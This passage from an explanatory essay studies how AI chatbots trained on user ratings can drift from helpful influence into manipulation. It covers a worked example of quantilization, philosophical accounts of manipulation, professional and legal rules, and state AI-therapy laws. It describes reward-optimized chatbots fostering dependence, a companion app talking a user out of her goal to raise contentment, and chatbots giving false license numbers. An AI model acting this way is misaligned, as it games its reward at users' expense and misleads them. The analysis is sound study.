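- 80 percent of the replies are ordinary, with a rating of 6 and a benefit of 4.
- 19 percent are unusually perceptive, with a rating of 8 and a benefit of 8.
- 1 percent make the client dependent on the therapist, with a rating of 10 and a benefit of −30.

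| Replies imitated | Share that create dependence | Average rating | Average benefit | Guaranteed benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1% | 6.42 | 4.42 | 4.42 |
| Top 50% | 2% | 6.84 | 4.84 | 2.84 |
| Top 20% | 5% | 8.10 | 6.10 | −1.90 |
| Top 10% | 10% | 8.20 | 4.20 | −11.80 |
| Top 5% | 20% | 8.40 | 0.40 | −31.60 |
| Top 1% | 100% | 10.00 | −30.00 | −190.00 |

Optimization helps at first because it replaces ordinary replies with perceptive ones. Once selection is narrowed to the top 20 percent, no ordinary replies remain, so narrowing it further replaces perceptive replies with harmful ones. The rating keeps rising throughout, so the developer would see nothing wrong. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that adjusting q seems to improve performance while adding risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

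The last column shows the lowest average benefit consistent with what the developer is assumed to know. It comes from a theorem of Taylor's:

average benefit ≥ average rating − k/q

Here k is the average amount by which the ratings overstate the benefit of the experts' replies, 2 points in this example. The guarantee weakens as soon as the developer starts selecting, even while the actual benefit is still rising.

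Repeated selection has the same effect. If the developer trains a model on the top half of the experts' replies, generates new replies with that model, and trains a second model on the top half of those, the second model imitates the top quarter of the experts' replies. After seven rounds, the latest model imitates less than the top 1 percent, which in this example are all harmful.

Selecting each reply separately also gives less protection against plans that take several replies. Keeping the top half of replies at each of ten turns can make a ten-reply sequence up to 2¹⁰ (1,024) times as likely as it was among the experts. A manipulative sequence that occurred in one in 10,000 expert conversations could then occur in about a tenth of the model's. Ranking whole conversations and keeping the top half would at most double the sequence's frequency, but the developer would need many more demonstrations.

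### Penalizing departures from the experts

Chatbot developers more often use a penalty. They first train a model by imitation, then use reinforcement learning with a reward that falls as the new model's behavior moves away from the original's:

rating − β × log(new probability of the reply / original probability)

The number β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. The best model under this objective multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(rating/β), then rescales the results so they add up to 1. In the example, a β of 2 raises the share of replies that create dependence from 1 to 5 percent, a β of 1 raises it to 20 percent, and a β of 0.5 raises it to 73 percent.

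Unlike quantilization, this penalty puts no fixed limit on how much more common a reply can become. If the score had no maximum and the harmful replies scored 14 instead of 10, their share at a β of 2 would be 29 percent instead of 5. Quantilization would treat them the same because it uses only the order of the scores. Carey also warns against adding a reward for imitation to the ordinary reward, because a high enough ordinary reward could then outweigh the imitation reward even for something no expert had ever done.

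Quantilization's guarantee relies on the formula above, which assumes that ratings never undervalue a reply. That assumption can fail in therapy, where a frightening elevator ride can be worth far more than the client's rating suggests. Ranking sessions by ratings would discard the ride in the first round. Carey shows that if a score can miss unlimited harms and unlimited benefits, exact imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee.

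Carey's experiments had mixed results. In three simulated tasks (driving a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop and playing pinball), the developer's score was deliberately flawed. The pure optimizers exploited the flaw each time and did worse than the quantilizers. But the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only with the robot. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied.

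To choose q or β sensibly, a developer would need to know how often the experts' replies do harm and how severe the harm is. Ratings can't provide this when clients give harmful replies the highest scores. A reviewer who read 1,000 of the example's replies would see about ten that create dependence, but would have to recognize them from the transcript.

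## What separates teaching and therapy from manipulation?

The amount a person changes is a poor guide for a reviewer checking transcripts for manipulation. A therapy client who loses a lifelong fear of elevators has changed far more than a shopper whom a salesman talked into buying an extended warranty, but the shopper is more likely to have been manipulated.

### Two changes with the same numbers

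Carroll and colleagues model Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories and Diana's workout with the same numbers, so we can't distinguish help from manipulation by the size, speed or direction of a change.

But the model doesn't let any version of a person directly score how one version turned into another, only what the system does. Diana might be happy to become someone who likes exercise as long as nobody lies to her, but the model can't record that condition. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending it so that scores can cover the change from one state of mind to another. Philosophers who write about manipulation are mostly trying to say which of these changes are acceptable.

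### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily discover. Someone who knows that a friend is trying to change their mind can take that into account, so the decision remains their own. In one example, friends parade martinis in front of a person who ought not to drink. In another, friends hear that someone plans an evening of drinking and quietly share articles about the calories in alcohol where that person will see them. Susser and colleagues count only the second as manipulation, even though it led to the better decision.

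Manipulation can be open, and guilt trips are the standard example. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* repeats a story by the philosopher Anne Barnhill in which Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father thinks the city is dangerous and tells her all weekend that he and her mother will be sick with fear. He hides nothing, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. In a nastier case, a worker openly tempts a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to drink so that she will lose a promotion.

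Susser and colleagues reply that such tactics amount to coercion if a person can't resist them, and that if she can, she has simply acted on a bad reason. This seems forced, because coercion normally requires a worse threat than a parent's worry, and people who fall for a trick also act on bad reasons.

Hidden influence can be harmless, too. Klenk mentions a patient who doesn't notice what a nurse does during an operation. Students rarely know why a teacher assigned one problem before another, and few would feel manipulated if they found out.

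### Bypassing reason

Another common idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, with a major revision in 2026) explains why this idea is hard to turn into a definition.

Bypassing reason, in the literal sense, would mean something like a subliminal message that makes people buy a drink without thinking. Guilt trips don't work like that, since Janice thought about her decision all weekend. If the phrase instead covers every influence other than giving reasons, then graphic warnings about smoking would be manipulative, and so would dressing up for a job interview.

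Exposure therapy is a problem for the loose version as well. Many people with a phobia already agree that the thing they fear is safe, so the treatment has to reduce a fear that argument hasn't. One could reply that riding in an elevator gives a person evidence that it is safe, and that becoming calmer in response is rational. But if reasoning includes having suitable emotions, someone has to say which emotions are suitable, and that is close to the original question of what separates therapy from manipulation.

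Massimo Renzo and others therefore describe manipulation as interference with a person's ability to respond to reasons. In Renzo's version, manipulators use their targets' reasoning against them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article objects that there are many kinds of reasons, so such accounts have to specify which ones matter. For example, Charlie, the client who thinks constant self-criticism keeps him from failing, has a reason to continue given his own beliefs, but not given his therapist's.

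### Trickery and pressure

On the trickery account, a manipulator gets someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, unwarranted guilt, or too much attention to something minor. This explains what was wrong with persuading the algebra student that they already understood. It doesn't explain nagging, because a teenager who asks every hour for a new phone isn't deceiving anyone.

Supporters of this account also disagree about whether manipulators must regard the state of mind they cause as faulty, or whether it only has to be faulty in fact. Janice's father sincerely believed that she ought to feel guilty about her trip to New York, so he manipulated her only under the second version, which requires only that her guilt was in fact excessive. That version is easier to apply to a chatbot, which may have no view on the matter, but someone still has to judge how much guilt is appropriate.

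The pressure account, on which a manipulator makes refusal unpleasant but stops short of coercion, does cover nagging. *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, describes a doctor who makes it clear that refusing a drug will upset them, and an intimidated patient who gives in. But some trickery involves no pressure, and a teacher who sets an exam date pressures students without manipulating them.

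Defining manipulation as trickery or pressure covers most cases, but doesn't explain what the two have in common. Noggle proposed in 2025 that both cause mistakes, with trickery producing mistaken beliefs or feelings and pressure getting people to act against their better judgment. Shlomo Cohen argues that no definition will work, because cases of manipulation only resemble one another to varying degrees.

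### Influence that isn't meant to give reasons

Most of these accounts assume a manipulator with intentions. An algorithm that tries out many notifications and keeps the ones that raise engagement may not intend anything, but if a person chose the same notifications to raise engagement, people might well call it manipulation.

Klenk's own account could cover this case. He defines manipulation as careless influence, where the influencer doesn't care whether the method shows people reasons to do what the influencer wants. He later renamed this the indifference view in *Rethinking Manipulation*, because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan carefully.

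Applied to AI, this view is more convincing as a warning about training than as a judgment of any single reply. Training on ratings favors replies that score highly, whether or not they give the user a reason for anything. The warning is that a chatbot trained this way will drop good reasons as soon as something else scores better. A strict reading, on which every such chatbot manipulates people even when it gives excellent advice, goes too far for a single reply, since a correct hint is useful wherever it came from.

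Manipulation can also benefit people. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a teacher manipulates a student into taking a class that later opens new careers to her and makes her better at examining her own views. On a common view, the manipulation still counts against what the teacher did, although the benefit may outweigh it. Good exam results therefore can't show that a tutor used acceptable means.

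### Asking the person beforehand

A developer could ask people what influence they accept instead of relying on the definitions. Omar's counselor did this on a small scale by asking permission to share a thought about his sleep.

Consent can separate teaching and therapy from manipulation if people can understand what they are agreeing to. L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that sometimes they can't. People who have never had a child can't know what it will be like for them, and having one may change what they care about, so they can't choose by imagining both lives and comparing them. Education has a milder version of this problem. A fifteen-year-old who finds poetry pointless can agree to take a poetry course, but she can't yet know what poems might come to mean to her.

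In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of *Aspiration*, Callard (2018) describes a related puzzle. If someone's new values follow from her old ones, she is only working out what she already cared about, but if they don't, she didn't bring about the change herself. Callard's solution is that a person's present efforts can depend on values she is still trying to acquire. For example, someone might take a music class because she suspects there is more in classical music than she can hear so far.

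Such a student can consent to a direction and a method, and can leave if the class turns out to be different from what she agreed to. The fifteen-year-old hasn't consented even to a direction and a method, yet most people would let her school teach her poetry. Requiring full prior consent would rule out much of ordinary education.

Consent can also conflict with what a person wants later. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice wants to eat better, so she tells her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. She agreed to the refusal in advance, but it isn't obvious that her earlier decision should override her later one.

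### Asking the person afterwards

Judging influence by whether the person later approves of it avoids the problem that people don't know in advance what they will come to value. But the influence may have produced the approval, as with Bob, who was converted, and Charlie, who became dependent.

Even ordinary choices affect later judgments. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially when their preferences were weak or uncertain to begin with. Many people who see a counselor because they can't decide whether to change have preferences like these.

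The philosopher Richard Pettigrew faced a similar problem when he was deciding whether to adopt a child. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he suggests that people in this position treat themselves as a group of present and future selves with different values. This is appealing for adoption, where the childless self and the parent both deserve a say. It is less appealing when a chatbot can create one of the selves, because it could create one that approves of whatever the chatbot does.

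Requiring approval both before and after would protect Bob, who objects beforehand, and Derek, who wants to be a poet but would hate the life. But it would rule out nudging Diana, unless the system had asked her on a day when she had more energy. It can also miss gradual change. Suppose a chatbot changes someone's outlook in 20 small steps, and she approves of each one both before and after. Every step passes, even if she would have been horrified at the start to hear where they led. To catch this, a developer would have to ask her early on about all the steps together.

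### Telling people how it worked

A person's approval is better evidence if they would still give it after a full explanation of the method. If the therapist told the man who fears elevators exactly why she had suggested the ride, he would probably still be grateful. A user might not be grateful to a companion app if she learned that it had made her feel guilty about leaving so that she would stay online.

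This test asks whether people would approve of a method once they knew about it, not whether the method would still work. A maths teacher who makes a deliberate mistake for the class to catch needs the students not to know it is deliberate, but most wouldn't mind finding out. Allowing only methods that work in the open would forbid this exercise. The approval test is more lenient, but it may allow too much. After his conversion, Bob could hear every detail of how it was done and still say he was lucky that somebody had shown him the truth.

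A developer could get a more independent answer by giving people on a waiting list an honest description of the method and its typical effects, then asking whether they want it. The developer could also tell a random half of current users how the system chooses its replies. If those users became much less satisfied than the other half, their satisfaction had probably depended on not knowing. Someone other than the chatbot would have to write the explanation, since a persuasive system could make almost any method sound good.

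### Judging how values change

Nora Ammann argues in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes. An AI can therefore wrong someone by leaving their values as they are. For example, a chatbot that kept agreeing with self-critical Charlie would stop him from coming to doubt his belief.

Ammann suggests that a change is more legitimate the more the person determines it. She leaves particular cases open to debate, and some are hard. If Alice freely binds her future self to a diet and later wants to break the agreement, either keeping it or breaking it could count as self-determination.

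Some of the differences between teaching or therapy and manipulation are visible in transcripts. Sharma and colleagues wrote instructions for identifying conversations in which a chatbot distorted a user's values. These instructions exclude cases where the user reflects on the chatbot's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the result is authentically their own, even if their position changed. They also exclude help with putting existing values into words. Reviewers can look for signs that a user weighed an argument or rejected part of it. A user's feeling of authenticity is weaker evidence, because Bob would report the same feeling.

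Besides their limits on later regret and inner conflict, Kanwal and Tran propose one on the amount of influence. At each time t, the developer estimates how far the person's preferences have moved from where they would have been under some baseline. The differences have to satisfy

difference(0) + difference(1) + … + difference(T) ≤ B

Here B is the total influence allowed, and a separate limit applies to the difference at each time. Kanwal and Tran suggest that developers who can't observe preferences directly compare the choices people would make in a fixed situation.

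Suppose an AI therapist treats the man who fears elevators for five weeks, and the developer tracks how likely he is to take an elevator when stairs are also available. Suppose also that a companion app slowly makes a lonely user less likely to accept a colleague's invitation. The numbers are invented, and B is 1.

| Case | Baseline | Difference in weeks 1 to 5 | Total | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
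| Elevator treatment | No treatment | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 | 2.9 | No |
| Elevator treatment | A human therapist | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Companion app | No app | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 | 0.75 | Yes |

If the baseline is no treatment, the man's recovery breaks the limit, while the lonely user's withdrawal does not. Kanwal and Tran partly anticipate this, saying that a human tutor may be the right baseline in education and that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate for problems such as addiction. Even with a good baseline, the limit measures only the size of a change, which was the same for Bob and Diana. The limit would be more useful for pausing sudden large shifts until someone has looked into them.

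Another limit, epistemic integrity, is closer to the trickery account. It forbids the system from increasing a person's factual errors on matters that shape what they want. If the belief is a forecast, the developer can measure the error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Suppose the algebra student puts the chance of passing at 50 percent, raises it to 90 percent after the tutor's persuasion, and then fails. The error rises from 0.25 to 0.81, so the persuasion breaks the limit. One exam is weak evidence, but the average over many students would show whether a tutor makes them overconfident.

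This is probably the easiest part of the proposal to measure, at least where there are facts to check, but it could still penalize good teaching. At Harvard, students felt they had learned less from the more effective physics class and liked its method less. A rule against increasing errors at any step might count their mistaken belief about how much they had learned as harm.

Finally, Kanwal and Tran propose, without stating it as a formula, that a system unsure of what someone wants should preserve or expand what the person can still choose. An unaided exam measures some of this for a student. For a therapy client, the developer could check whether he can now ride elevators alone, or whether he still has friends he could call.

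### Four cases

Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy readers will find a practical suggestion from Barnhill, who argues that applied ethics can often do without an agreed definition. It can identify the feature that makes an influence seem manipulative and ask whether that feature is a problem. The table does this for four cases:

- A therapist explains exposure treatment to the man who fears elevators, and he agrees to ride one.
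- A teacher knows the answer to a student's question but asks a guiding question instead.
- A counselor wants Omar to drink less and uses motivational interviewing to bring out his reasons for doing so, without mentioning this goal.
- Nadia has moved to a new city and hopes to make friends. A companion app keeps telling her that she is fine as she is, until she stops hoping and feels content.

| Question | Elevator ride | Withheld answer | Omar's counseling | Nadia's companion |
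|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the influence hidden? | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Does it bypass reason? | Disputed | No | Disputed | Disputed |
| Does it cause a faulty state of mind? | No | No | Depends on the goal | Depends on her prospects |
| Does it use pressure? | Possibly | A little | Little | No |
| Did the person agree beforehand? | Yes | Only to the lesson | Only to talk | No |
| Would the person approve later? | Probably | Often | Probably | Yes |
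| Would approval survive disclosure? | Probably | Probably | Unclear | Unclear |
| Likely verdict | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable if he knows the goal | Manipulative |

The elevator ride does well on nearly every question, but only because of how the therapist conducts it. If she told the man they were just going to look at the lobby and then pulled him into the elevator, he might recover equally well, but most people would still object. Consent also gets more complicated at the elevator door, where he may want to go home. The therapist can remind him why he agreed, but if she shows that his leaving would hurt her, she is behaving like the doctor who pressured a patient into taking a drug.

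The student can see that the teacher is withholding the answer but may not know why. Explaining the reason would solve this, and a short talk about active learning seemed to make Harvard students more favorable toward it. The accounts disagree about a teacher who pretends not to know the answer. This small deception fails the trickery test, though many students would forgive it. Pressure is a bigger concern when the student has an assignment due in an hour and nobody else to ask.

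The criteria conflict most in Omar's case. The counselor draws out reasons he really has, which is evidence against trickery, but gives more attention to his reasons for drinking less than to his reasons for continuing as he is. On the trickery account, this is a fault if it makes him overlook something important. It probably doesn't when the goal is to cut down from four beers a night, but it could if the goal were more questionable. Omar's later approval doesn't show whether he was manipulated, because he came with mixed feelings and may value the decision more because he made it.

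The counselor could resolve much of this by saying at the start, "I think drinking less would help you, and I'd like to talk about that. Is that all right?" The influence would no longer be hidden, and Omar could object to the goal or leave. He would still need to be free to do so, which is less certain if his doctor or employer sent him.

Nadia's case would pass a test of later approval, perhaps with the highest rating of the four. The companion doesn't pressure her, and it may never say anything false. But she came for help making friends and never agreed to stop wanting them.

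But lowering someone's hopes can also be good therapy. A runner with a permanent injury may need help to stop wanting to win races. Philosophers call a preference adaptive if it has adjusted to what seems possible. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) named the problem after the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) replies that many such preferences are reasonable if the person endorses them. But Nadia's endorsement is weak evidence that her preference is reasonable, because the companion helped produce it.

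Nadia's prospects are better evidence. The runner can't get his old knee back, but Nadia could probably have made friends, and the companion gave her no reason to believe she couldn't. If its training rewards contentment, the companion also benefits from her resignation, which is the situation Klenk's account describes. A developer could ask users at the start what they hope for, then ask a few months later about each hope they no longer mention. Someone who learned that a goal was out of reach, or found something she preferred, should be able to say what changed her mind. If Nadia can say only that it stopped bothering her, a human reviewer should read her conversations with the companion.

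## How do professions limit undue influence?

A reviewer who read Nadia's conversations would have to judge the companion app without an agreed definition of manipulation. Psychologists, doctors and teachers make similar judgments about their own work. Their professions let them influence people strongly, but restrict how they do it and what they may gain from it.

### Rules for therapists, doctors and teachers

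The American Psychological Association (APA) is the main professional body for psychologists in the United States. In its *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2002, last amended in 2016), the APA tells psychologists to guard against anything "that might lead to misuse of their influence." The code doesn't define manipulation, but it sets rules for situations that are easier to recognize.

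The rule on informed consent requires a psychologist to explain early on what therapy will involve, how it is likely to go and what it will cost. If the technique isn't established, the psychologist must also explain the risks and the alternatives. The therapist treating the man who fears elevators can press him to do something he dreads because the man already knows that this is the treatment.

Under psychologists' ethics code, a psychologist couldn't hire a client to work in her family's shop if the second role might impair her judgment or lead her to exploit him. The code permits second roles that carry no such risk. Psychologists may not exploit anyone they have authority over, including students, or ask current clients for testimonials. They must also end therapy once the client clearly no longer needs it, is unlikely to benefit, or is getting worse because of it.

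Medicine also has guidance on how doctors should influence patients' decisions. In *Shared Decision Making* (2012), Glyn Elwyn and colleagues describe three steps. The doctor tells the patient that there is a choice, explains the benefits and harms of each option, and helps the patient work out what matters most to them. *Decision making and consent* (2020), from the UK's General Medical Council, allows doctors to recommend an option but requires them to respect the patient's right to refuse it.

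Schools can't rely on consent in the same way, because children have to attend. In 1976, West German educators from rival political camps met in Beutelsbach, and their discussion produced three principles for teaching politics. Teachers must not impose opinions on pupils in a way that keeps them from forming their own. They must present a topic as controversial if scholars and politicians dispute it. They must also help pupils work out their own interests. Under these principles, a teacher can push hard for the right answer in algebra but can't push pupils to support a political party. Someone still has to decide which questions count as controversial, and people disagree about that too.

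### When the law asks for an explanation

English and American courts can cancel a gift or contract obtained through undue influence. The person who made the gift or signed the contract can try to prove improper pressure directly, but this is difficult if nobody else witnessed it.

English law therefore offers a second way to prove undue influence, which the House of Lords restated in *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)* (2001). The claimant shows that they trusted the other person to look after their interests, and that the transaction needs explaining. A patient's gift of a house to a doctor would need explaining, unlike a box of chocolates. The court then infers undue influence unless the other side can show that the claimant decided freely, for example after independent advice. For some relationships, such as doctor and patient or solicitor and client, the law presumes that one side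 had influence over the other.

These relationships get closer scrutiny because people who trust an adviser stop checking the advice. The adviser also usually knows more about how the decision was made, so it makes sense to ask the adviser to explain it.

A court can find undue influence even when the person who benefited meant well. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman had joined a religious sisterhood, vowed poverty and obedience, and given her property to its head. The judges didn't think the head of the sisterhood had acted selfishly, but most of them would have returned what was left of the property if the woman hadn't waited about six years after leaving to ask for it.

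American courts also look for signs of pressure. In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), a California teacher had just been arrested and had gone some 40 hours without sleep when two of his superiors came to his apartment and got him to resign. The court let his case go ahead and listed typical signs of excessive persuasion, including an unusual time or place, a demand to finish at once, several persuaders against one person, and claims that there is no time to consult anyone.

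The APA code similarly puts the burden of proof on the psychologist. It forbids sex with former clients for two years after therapy ends and, with rare exceptions, after that. A psychologist who claims an exception must show that there was no exploitation, considering factors such as the intensity of the therapy and the client's mental state.

Nadia probably couldn't sue over an abandoned goal, since the doctrine mostly covers property and contracts. But a developer could use the same structure. Nadia confides in the companion every night, and she has given up the goal she came with. Those two facts could be enough to start a review. The developer would then have to use its records to explain why she changed, and Nadia wouldn't have to prove that anyone had manipulated her.

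### Which rules could a developer train on?

A developer could use a professional rule in four ways. It could reward a model for following the rule, or make the rule a hard constraint that no amount of reward can outweigh. It could also keep the rule out of training and use it to evaluate the finished model, or treat the rule as a duty of the company rather than the model.

| What the rule controls | Example from the professions | Most suitable use for AI |
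|---|---|---|
| Goal | The client agrees to the aim of treatment | Reward, with a check on changed goals |
| Means | No deception or pressure | Hard constraint for clear cases, evaluation for the rest |
| Practitioner's interests | No role in which money could distort judgment | Institutional duty |
| Dependence | Therapy ends when the client no longer needs it | Evaluation, plus a few hard constraints |
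| Outside review | A licensing board hears complaints | Institutional duty |

A reward could measure progress toward a goal that the user wrote down at the start. Users must be free to revise their goals, but this lets the model get more reward by talking them into easier ones, as Nadia's companion did. Someone other than the model should review the revisions.

A hard constraint on methods of influence works when a single reply shows the violation, such as a false claim to be a licensed doctor or "decide now, there's no time to ask anyone." Slowly discouraging someone from consulting friends is much harder to detect in any one reply. A model can learn to use whatever pressure an automated detector misses, so it is safer to keep some tests for evaluation only.

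Scoring replies cannot enforce the rule about the practitioner's interests, because that rule restricts who may choose the score and for what purpose. To follow it, an AI company would have to keep retention and sales out of the reward and out of decisions about which version to release. Human professionals can have the same conflict of interest. A therapist who charges by the hour earns more when a client stays, which is one reason to have a rule about ending therapy.

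Rewarding a chatbot for ending treatment would also reward it for driving people away. A developer could instead test whether former users manage well alone, and whether current users could. Hard constraints suit a few clear cases, such as a chatbot that keeps talking after a user says goodbye. One person Vecchione and colleagues interviewed told a chatbot to stop asking questions, but it still had the last word. The researchers contrast this with clinical care, where the gaps between sessions give patients time to practice coping on their own.

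Ending support too abruptly can also do harm. The APA code tells psychologists to plan for interruptions and, where possible, to prepare clients for the end of therapy and suggest other providers. Another of Vecchione's participants spent months building a romantic companion in ChatGPT and felt that OpenAI had "lobotomized" the companion when it withdrew the model. The company is responsible for giving notice of such changes, since it decides when to replace a model.

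### Recovered-memory therapy

In the 1980s and 1990s, some therapists believed that problems such as depression and eating disorders often came from childhood sexual abuse that the client had repressed. They tried to bring the memories back with hypnosis, guided imagery and dream interpretation. They might tell a client who remembered nothing to imagine what could have happened, and a vivid image then seemed to confirm the theory.

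These methods can create false memories. In *The Formation of False Memories* (1995), Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 people short accounts of childhood events, one of them an invented story about getting lost in a shopping mall. Seven came to remember the invented event fully or in part. The experiment shows that suggestion can produce a memory, but getting lost is far less distressing than abuse, so the result doesn't show how often therapists produced memories of abuse.

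Many people do remember abuse after years of not thinking about it. In *The Reality of Recovered Memories* (2007), Elke Geraerts and colleagues looked for independent evidence of the abuse, such as another victim or a confession. They found it for 45 percent of the people who had always remembered their abuse, 37 percent of those who had recalled it unexpectedly outside therapy, and none of the 16 who had recovered their memories in therapy. Missing evidence doesn't prove that a memory is false, and 16 is a small group, but the contrast fits the results of the experiments on suggestion.

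The practice was fairly widespread. Debra Poole and colleagues surveyed American and British practitioners for *Psychotherapy and the Recovery of Memories of Childhood Sexual Abuse* (1995). A quarter of them considered recovering memories an important part of treatment, thought they could spot clients with hidden memories as early as the first session, and used at least two techniques to recover them. In a 2019 survey of 2,326 American adults by Lawrence Patihis and Mark Pendergrast, 5 percent reported that in therapy they had recovered memories of abuse they hadn't had before.

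Most of the usual safeguards didn't help much here. The clients wanted help and agreed to the treatment. The therapists were mostly sincere, so a rule against deliberate deception wouldn't have stopped them. Clients who came to believe in the memories could approve of the therapy afterwards, just as Bob approves of his conversion. When a client got worse, the therapist could explain it as the pain of facing the truth.

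Professional judgment was part of the problem. The APA code defines "reasonable" conduct by the prevailing judgment of psychologists doing similar work, and that standard is weak when many of them share a mistake. The APA set up a working group on the subject in the 1990s, but its clinicians and memory researchers published opposing reports.

An AI system could have learned the same practice from nearly every training signal considered so far. A system trained to imitate these therapists would have copied it, a sincere overseer would have approved of it, and coders using a memory-recovery manual would have rated it highly. Outside evidence did more to expose it, including experiments on suggestion, attempts to corroborate the memories, and former clients who withdrew their accusations.

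### How well do professions enforce their rules?

Lawsuits eventually made recovered-memory therapy expensive for its providers. In 1997, a Chicago hospital and two doctors settled for $10.6 million with Patricia Burgus, a former patient who had come to believe during treatment that she had taken part in a satanic cult. In 1999, Illinois suspended the license of her psychiatrist, Bennett Braun, for two years, more than a decade after he began treating her.

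Even a clear rule can go unenforced if clients don't complain. The APA code forbids sex with current clients without exception. Kenneth Pope and Valerie Vetter surveyed psychologists about clients who had had sex with an earlier therapist (*Prior Therapist-Patient Sexual Involvement Among Patients Seen by Psychologists*, 1991). The psychologists described 958 such clients and thought that about 90 percent had been harmed, but only 12 percent had filed a formal complaint. These are secondhand reports about people who went back to therapy, so the true share could be higher or lower. Clients probably report subtle pressure even less often than they report sex with a therapist.

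The APA can expel members who break its rules, but only a state licensing board can stop someone from practicing as a licensed psychologist. Australia's regulator has gone further and written its own rules. HPCA's *The new Code of conduct for psychologists* (2026) explains that authorities in New South Wales have judged conduct by the regulator's code since December 2025. Before that, the standards came from a professional society's code.

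The APA is also revising its ethics code. Its draft (American Psychological Association, 2024) added a section on technology, and the August 2026 convention program, *Ethics Committee Presents*, still lists the revision as under way.

### State laws on AI therapy

Several US states have barred AI from practicing therapy because it has no license that could be revoked. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which became law in 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and keeping notes, but may not let it talk with clients therapeutically, make treatment decisions by itself or detect emotions. The fine is up to $10,000 per violation.

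The act also strictly defines the consent a therapist needs before using AI to help with a recorded session. The client must agree in writing to that specific use and can withdraw later. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count, and neither does an agreement obtained by deception.

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Illinois, Nevada, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont, but their laws differ. Vermont prohibits AI from delivering mental health services independently, while Tennessee only prohibits systems that present themselves as qualified professionals (Becker's Behavioral Health, *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026*, 2026). Rhode Island's law takes effect in January 2027.

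These laws mostly control who provides therapy, not how the provider influences people. Illinois would bar a company from offering the public a therapy chatbot even if it had done well in trials, but the state exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. Before the 2026 laws passed, Newsday reported that many AI therapy laws didn't cover general chatbots such as ChatGPT. The people in Vecchione's study relied on general chatbots, so a ban on products sold as therapy wouldn't change their situation.

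Utah regulates the companies that offer mental health chatbots. Quartz (2026) describes a state law that requires the chatbots to disclose that they are machines, forbids companies to sell users' health details, and sets fines of up to $2,500 per violation. Companies can protect themselves from some claims by filing a detailed safety policy. Manatt's *AI Use in Mental Health* explains that the policy must involve a licensed therapist in development and put users' safety ahead of engagement metrics. That priority is close to the professions' rule on conflicts of interest, but a written policy doesn't show what the company actually rewards.

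New York requires companion chatbots to detect signs of self-harm and respond to them. In October 2026, it also restricted how these chatbots behave with children, according to the Associated Press' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Many more rules may follow, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills that year.

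Enforcement has only begun. Pennsylvania sued the role-playing site Character.AI in May 2026 over a chatbot that had claimed to be a licensed doctor. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that a reporter then chose 10 popular companion and role-playing chatbots to test, and chatbots on five sites gave a false Pennsylvania license number when prompted. A false license is about the easiest violation to recognize, so the results are a bad sign for rules against subtler influence.

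Character.AI's bankruptcy shows why voluntary rules may not last. The company had restricted what minors could do on the site, but 40 attorneys general warned the court that a buyer could lift those restrictions, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). A buyer might also acquire the company's records of users' private conversations about their mental health.

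### Advice from psychologists and rules from developers

The APA's *Use of Generative AI Chatbots and Wellness Applications for Mental Health* (2025) advises people not to use chatbots in place of a qualified professional and calls for safeguards against unhealthy dependence. Its guidance for members, *Ethical Guidance for AI in the Professional Practice of Health Service Psychology* (2025), holds psychologists who use AI responsible for their patients' safety and privacy. Vaile Wright, who works on health care innovation at the APA, told the *Daily Herald* that therapists validate their clients but must also help them challenge unhealthy thoughts.

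The American Psychological Association may have a conflict of interest of its own. A notice on its website lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as founding supporters of its center for behavioral science and AI. That doesn't show that its advice is biased.

Anthropic and OpenAI publish rules for how their models should behave. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude says reliance is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want a programming lesson, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. When a user relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may give it while helping them find support elsewhere. The constitution also treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign.

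The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells models not to flatter users or agree with them just to please them. Its section on respecting users' ties to other people discourages replies that isolate users or encourage them to rely emotionally on the assistant.

These rules cover much of what the professions' rules on means and dependence cover, and both companies use their documents in training. But "endorse on reflection" has the same weakness as any test of later approval, because a dependent user may endorse the dependence. Each company also writes the rules, trains the model, judges whether it complies and earns money from its use, whereas a therapist's client can complain to a board that the therapist doesn't run.

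### A well-being mode that users choose

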